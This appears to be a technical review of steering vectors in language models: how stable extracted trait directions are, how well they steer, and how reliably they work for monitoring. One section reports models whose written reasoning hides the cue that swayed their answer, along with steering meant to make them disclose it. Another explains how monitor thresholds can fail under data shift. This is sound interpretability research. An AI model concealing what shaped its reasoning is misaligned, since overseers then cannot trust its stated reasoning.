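Steering worked best for abstract dispositions in Bas and Novak's results. They suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Marie Curie is a concrete target, so these results count against the assumption that concrete traits are easier in general. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that concrete traits have more stable directions, since a direction for Marie Curie could recur exactly and still fail to make the model talk like her.

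The ranking also seems to depend on steering strength. When Bas and Novak varied it, archetypes and formatting cues reached the highest scores, and personality traits peaked lower.

They also tested whether a larger separation between positive and negative examples predicted better steering, and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.045 over the 50 behaviours). This doesn't necessarily rule out weak contrast as a cause of poor steering, because it is unclear how they measured separation. They describe it as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in trait scores in another. If they used the raw length of the activation difference, noise would inflate it, so a large separation could mean either a strong contrast or a noisy one.

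*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* looks at 36 writing preferences in two models. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and capitals for emphasis were among the ten easiest to steer in both models. This fits the idea that concrete traits are easier to steer, but formal and informal tone, which are vaguer, were also among the ten easiest in both. Rhyme, screenplay format and writing in the third person were among the ten hardest in both, although they are concrete enough for a reader to check in seconds.

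The paper's explanation is that the easy traits affect the whole response, while rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. Affecting only a few tokens could make a trait's direction less stable as well as less useful. If a trait changes the activations at only one token in ten, averaging over the response leaves a tenth of the difference found at those tokens. Noise from the choice of topic affects every token, so averaging doesn't shrink it in the same way. A precisely defined trait could therefore have a very weak contrast.

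### A test that could decide it

To find out whether vagueness itself matters, researchers need to measure it separately from everything else that makes a trait difficult. A test could run as follows:

1. Choose about 85 traits that range from precise to vague, with abstract and harmful examples at every level.
2. Have 20 raters read each description and decide which of 30 varied responses show the trait. The more they disagree, the vaguer the description. They should finish before anyone computes a direction.
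3. Have three generator models write two prompt sets each for every trait.
4. Use the same number of prompt pairs and response pairs in every set, such as ten and 100.
5. Select the responses so that the average gap between the judge's scores for the two ends is about the same for every trait.
6. Compute the noise-corrected cosine between prompt sets for each trait, and correlate it with vagueness.

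With 85 traits, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level. It requires 102,000 usable responses after filtering, which means generating considerably more.

A minimum score is not enough to match the contrast across traits. The 50-point minimum that Lu and colleagues used, for example, removes the weakest contrasts but still allows one trait to have a gap of 55 and another a gap of 95. However, if vague descriptions lead to responses that express the trait only weakly, the weaker contrast is part of the harm that vagueness does, and matching hides it. The researchers should therefore report the correlation both with and without matching.

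If vague traits still have lower cosines after matching, the next step is to label the behaviours in the responses and give all of a trait's prompt sets the same mix of behaviours. Suppose precise traits have an average cosine of 0.85 and vague ones 0.60. If equalising the mix raises the vague traits to 0.83, the variety of behaviours explains nearly all of the gap. If they stay at 0.60, something else causes the gap, perhaps how the target model processes the prompts.

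Comparing different traits leaves some doubt about whether vagueness causes the instability, because "evil" and "uses bullet points" differ in many other ways. A second experiment could keep the same word and change only its description. One version would say just "sycophantic", and three others would define it as flattery, as agreement with false claims, or as yielding under pressure. Precise definitions tend to be longer, so a fifth version should add words without narrowing the meaning. If the three precise versions each give more stable directions than both vague ones, vagueness is the likely cause, and researchers could fix much of the instability by writing more precise descriptions.

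## Whether an unstable direction still works

How much a low cosine matters depends on how a researcher uses the direction. Two directions with a cosine of 0.4 may steer a model equally well on average, or rank its responses in nearly the same order. But they can fail on different questions, and similar results don't show that they represent the same thing.

### Directional agreement and steering success

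Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has the most systematic evidence on steering. For each of his 36 two-choice datasets, Braun computed a direction from 250 pairs and added it to Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations while the model answered 500 new questions. He measured how much this raised the trait answer's logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) relative to the other answer's. A negative change means that steering pushed the model away from the trait answer.

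Datasets with higher directional agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions pushed the wrong way. On the six datasets easiest to steer, the average effect was 2.12 to 3.15 logits, depending on the type of prompt used for extraction, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions went the wrong way. On the six hardest, about half went the wrong way.

Braun also divided the average length of a single pair's activation difference by the length of the direction. This ratio was about 2 for the easiest datasets and above 4 for the hardest. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, directional agreement is roughly one over this ratio, so it is about 0.5 for the easiest datasets and below 0.25 for the hardest. The corresponding noise ratios are about 3 and above 15.

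On the hard datasets, the direction is quite stable but still steers badly. With a noise ratio of 15, directions from two fresh samples of 250 pairs would have an expected cosine of 0.94, so sampling noise is probably not the main reason steering fails. A more likely reason is that the trait changes the activations differently from question to question, so no single vector suits them all. The shorter workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly concludes that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction.

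Part of the link between agreement and effect size may come from vector length alone. Braun added each direction at its raw length, and averaging differences that disagree gives a shorter vector. If two datasets have equally long differences but ratios of 2 and 4, the second dataset's vector is half as long and so has a weaker effect. The share of questions pushed the wrong way is better evidence, because shortening a vector mostly changes the size of its effect, not the sign. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would remove this doubt.

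Braun found a second predictor, which is how well the two kinds of activation separate along the direction. He measured this as the distance between their averages divided by their typical spread. For hard datasets, the two groups overlapped. Trained classifiers found directions that separated the groups completely even on a hard dataset, but this is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because Braun tested the classifiers on their own training data. A classifier can perfectly separate 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each even if the labels are random.

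### Different directions with similar average effects

Braun's seven prompt types gave directions whose pairwise cosines were as low as 0.07, yet all seven made the trait answer more likely on average, and none was consistently best. A dataset that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations often above 0.8. Correlations across individual questions were much lower, and those between the direction from worked examples alone and many of the others were negative.

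To see how all of this can be true, suppose that a vector's effect on a question is its dot product with the question's sensitivities, meaning how much each activation entry raises the trait answer. This is a good approximation for small vectors. In an invented example with three entries, two prompt types give the directions (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), which have a cosine of 0.2. A question's sensitivities are (m, x, y), where m is the same for every question in a dataset, while x and y vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The two effects are then

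m + 2x and m + 2y

| Dataset | m | Average effect of either direction | Questions each direction pushes the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to steer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 46% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| Easy to steer | 2 | 2 | 16% |

(The percentages assume that x and y follow a normal distribution.)

The two directions have the same average effect in every dataset, so their averages correlate perfectly across datasets. Within a dataset, their effects on individual questions are unrelated. In the medium dataset, each direction fails on 31% of the questions, but both fail on only about 10%. Braun's figures are similar, with 29% to 43% of all questions pushed the wrong way, depending on the prompt type.

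A negative correlation on individual questions needs a further explanation. One possibility is that each direction also favours a particular answer letter. If one direction favours "A" and another favours "B", each will tend to help on the questions where the other does harm. Random sampling can't explain the disagreement, because Braun read the logits directly instead of sampling text.

Anyone who wants to use steering in practice therefore needs to know more than the average effect. Replacing one direction with another could leave the average unchanged while harming a different set of users. A comparison of averages, like *PERSONA*'s test of generator models, can't detect this.

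Braun acknowledges that his comparison may have favoured the direction extracted from the prompts with only a supplied answer, because all the test questions used the same format as those prompts.

### Steering for faithful reasoning

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* examines directions extracted from different datasets rather than different prompts. The models answered multiple-choice questions that contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. The trait was mentioning the cue in the written reasoning.

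Steering worked best in Gemma-3 12B. With the Stanford cue, steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU (general knowledge), 10 on BBH (mostly reasoning puzzles) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science). On MMLU, the share of cue-following answers that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%.

The study computed a direction from each dataset and another from all three pooled.

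| Directions compared | Cosine in Gemma-3 12B | Cosine in Qwen-3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| GPQA and pooled | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| MMLU and pooled | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| BBH and GPQA | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| BBH and MMLU | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| BBH and pooled | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The Gemma directions from GPQA, MMLU and the pooled data align well, at 0.72 to 0.91. But the pooled data include the GPQA and MMLU examples, so only the 0.78 between GPQA and MMLU is a comparison of directions from separate data.

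The BBH direction in Gemma aligns with none of the others, yet it makes the model mention the cue more often on MMLU. It comes from layer 3, while the others come from layers 10, 15 and 27. Later layers process anything added at layer 3, and by layer 10 the result may resemble the MMLU direction. To test this, one could add the BBH direction at layer 3 and measure the cosine between the resulting change in layer 10 activations and the MMLU direction. A high value would mean the two directions do much the same thing, even though the cosine between them is 0.04.

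Qwen's directions, by contrast, are moderately similar across datasets, but steering with them had almost no effect on BBH or MMLU and added only about 5 points on GPQA. A direction can recur across datasets because it correlates with the behaviour, even if it has little influence on it.

The effect of a direction depended mainly on the dataset the researchers tested it on. When they tested a direction on a dataset other than the one it came from, its effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own direction, but at only 0.22 with its effect on its original dataset. Some of the 0.97 reflects shared noise, because both effects were measured on the same test questions. With separate questions the correlation was 0.75, and after a correction for the smaller samples it was consistent with 1. However, only Gemma on MMLU showed a large effect, so that one case probably accounts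 for much of the correlation.

The study also built vectors by optimising them until the model was likely to write a chosen text that acknowledged the cue or resolved to consider hints. These vectors were almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means directions, with cosines between −0.04 and 0.04. On MMLU, all four construction methods raised acknowledgement in Gemma by 24 to 28 points. The study concludes that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction.

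This conclusion is plausible, but the two findings come from different datasets. The cosines are for GPQA, where the difference-of-means direction added 6 points with a margin of error of 9, so there was hardly any effect to compare. Cosines for the MMLU vectors would make the argument much stronger.

The experiments also lack a control with random vectors of the same length. On GPQA, 22% of responses began to mention the cue under steering and 16% stopped, so the effect looks partly like a general disturbance. That explanation is less likely on MMLU, where 29% began and only 3% stopped.

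### When cosine misleads about measurement

To monitor a trait, a researcher scores each response by taking the dot product of its activation with the trait direction. Two directions are interchangeable for ranking responses if their scores correlate highly. The correlation depends on the data as well as on the angle between the directions.

The directions a = (1, 1, 0) and b = (1, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose the three activation entries vary independently, with variances of 10, 1 and 1. The scores along a and b share only the first entry, which has a variance of 10, so their covariance is 10. Each score has a variance of 10 + 1 = 11, so the correlation between them is 10/11, or about 0.91.

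The general formula is

r = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which contains the variance of each entry and the covariance of every pair of entries. We can call r the covariance-weighted similarity. It equals the ordinary cosine when all entries are uncorrelated and have the same variance. There is no need to compute the whole matrix, because scoring a set of responses with both directions and correlating the scores gives the same number.

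Cosine can also overstate how closely two directions' scores agree. The directions (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine of 0.92. If the first entry of the activations has a variance of 0.04 and the second has a variance of 1, the covariance of the scores is 25 × 0.04 − 1 = 0, so the scores are uncorrelated.

Real activations also vary more along some directions than others, which may be why the two preference directions in *Reward Basis Decomposition* scored new comparisons almost alike despite their low cosine similarity.

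Two directions may give highly correlated scores on one dataset but not on another. In the three-entry example, suppose the first entry varies mainly with the topic of the conversation. If a company monitors a chatbot that discusses only insurance, the variance of that entry might drop from 10 to 0.1. The correlation between the scores would then fall from 0.91 to 0.1/1.1 = 0.09, although neither direction has changed.

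A shift in the average score can make an alarm threshold unreliable even if the correlation stays the same. If every response in the new data has 5 added to its second entry, the scores from direction a rise by 5 and those from direction b don't change. An alarm with a threshold chosen on the old data would then go off much more often for a than for b. Researchers should therefore check both the correlation and the thresholds on data like those they will monitor.

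Scores from two directions can also correlate because both directions measure something other than the trait. If (1, 1, 0) came from "sycophantic" and (1, 0, 1) from "humorous", their scores would still correlate at 0.91. The correlation between directions for the same trait should therefore be compared with the correlation between directions for unrelated traits, as with the cosine. Correlating the scores within each topic or task would also remove variation between topics or tasks that is unrelated to the trait.

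### Personality scores from activations

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use trait directions to measure a model's own personality. Their method needs three sets of responses, which show the trait, its opposite and the model's behaviour under a neutral prompt. A judge model scores the responses that show the trait and those that show its opposite. The activations then determine where the neutral responses lie between the two:

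c = (h_neutral − h_opposite) · v / (v · v)

score = s_opposite + c × (s_trait − s_opposite)

Here v is the trait direction, each h is an average activation, and each s is an average score from the judge. The method limits c to values between 0 and 1. For extraversion in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge's average score was 15.0 for the introverted responses and 75.5 for the extraverted ones. The final score was 42.9, so c was about 0.46.

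Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement with ten sets of prompts and compared it with two personality questionnaires and with open-ended answers scored by a judge. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores across prompt sets, averaged here over the Big Five traits.

| Method | Qwen, changed questions | Llama-3-8B, changed questions | Qwen, changed role or instruction | Llama-3-8B, changed role or instruction |
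|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 9.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 7.0 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Free answers with a judge | 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Activation-based score | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The activation-based scores are clearly the most stable, but the comparison with the questionnaires is only approximate because the prompts changed in different ways. The questionnaire variants reworded the same items or added a line about a role. The variants for free answers and the activation-based method used different questions or reworded the instructions telling the model to show the trait or its opposite.

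Some of the stability comes from the formula. In a separate test with English prompts, the judge's average scores for agreeableness were 80.5 and 98.5. The final score must lie between them, so even an arbitrary direction could change it by at most 18 points.

We get nearly the same results as the full method if we ignore the activations and take the midpoint of the judge's two averages for each trait.

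| Trait, Qwen with English prompts | Midpoint of the judge's averages | Activation-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| Extraversion | 45.3 | 42.9 |
| Agreeableness | 89.5 | 93.4 |
| Neuroticism | 39.3 | 36.6 |

The largest difference is 3.9 points, and the two profiles correlate at 0.999, so the activations contribute little to the profile in this case. Ma and colleagues report that their profiles correlate with those from free answers at 0.95 and 0.99 in the two models, but the midpoints would probably agree about as well. Computing the midpoint's standard deviation over the ten prompt sets would show whether the activations add to the stability.

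The stable scores also don't show that the trait directions are stable. Suppose one prompt set gives the direction (4, 0) and another gives (0, 4), and the neutral responses lie halfway between the two ends in both cases. Then c is 0.5 for both sets, and the scores are identical if the judge's averages are, even though the cosine between the directions is 0. Ma and colleagues would need to compare the directions themselves to rule this out.

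### Which test suits which use

For monitoring, the best test is to score the same new responses with both directions. The responses should come from the kind of conversation the researcher plans to monitor, and people or an independent judge should label them for the trait. The correlation between the scores shows whether the directions are interchangeable, and the labels show whether either direction detects the trait. The researcher should also count the responses that only one direction flags. If there are few of these and both directions match the labels well, a cosine of 0.4 between them is not a problem for monitoring.

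For steering, the researcher should scale the two directions to the same length and add each at several strengths while the model answers the same new questions. The researcher should then compare the average effect, the share of answers shifted the wrong way, the correlation between the two directions' effects across questions, and how coherent the text remains, using random vectors of the same length as a control. A low cosine between the directions is still a useful early warning that they may fail on different questions.

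To support a claim about how the model represents a trait, researchers need to measure the cosine between directions extracted with different wordings, prompts and generator models, and correct it for noise. If equally good prompts give directions with a corrected cosine of 0.4, there is no basis for calling any one of those directions the model's direction for the trait. Good steering results can't replace this test. In experiments with two models and five traits, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found that adding perpendicular components to a steering vector left its effect on behaviour essentially unchanged. Adding a perpendicular component as long as the original vector would lower the cosine between the old and new vectors to 0.71.

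A model can represent a trait consistently even if the directions extracted for it have low cosines with each other, because the representation may need more than one dimension. To test this, a researcher could extract a direction with each of six kinds of prompt and check how much of the sixth direction is a combination of the other five. Suppose the sixth has a cosine of 0.4 with each of the others, but a combination of them accounts for 90% of its squared length. If the same five directions account for much less of an unrelated trait's direction, the trait probably occupies a small, stable subspace of activation space, and each kind of prompt picks out a different direction within it.
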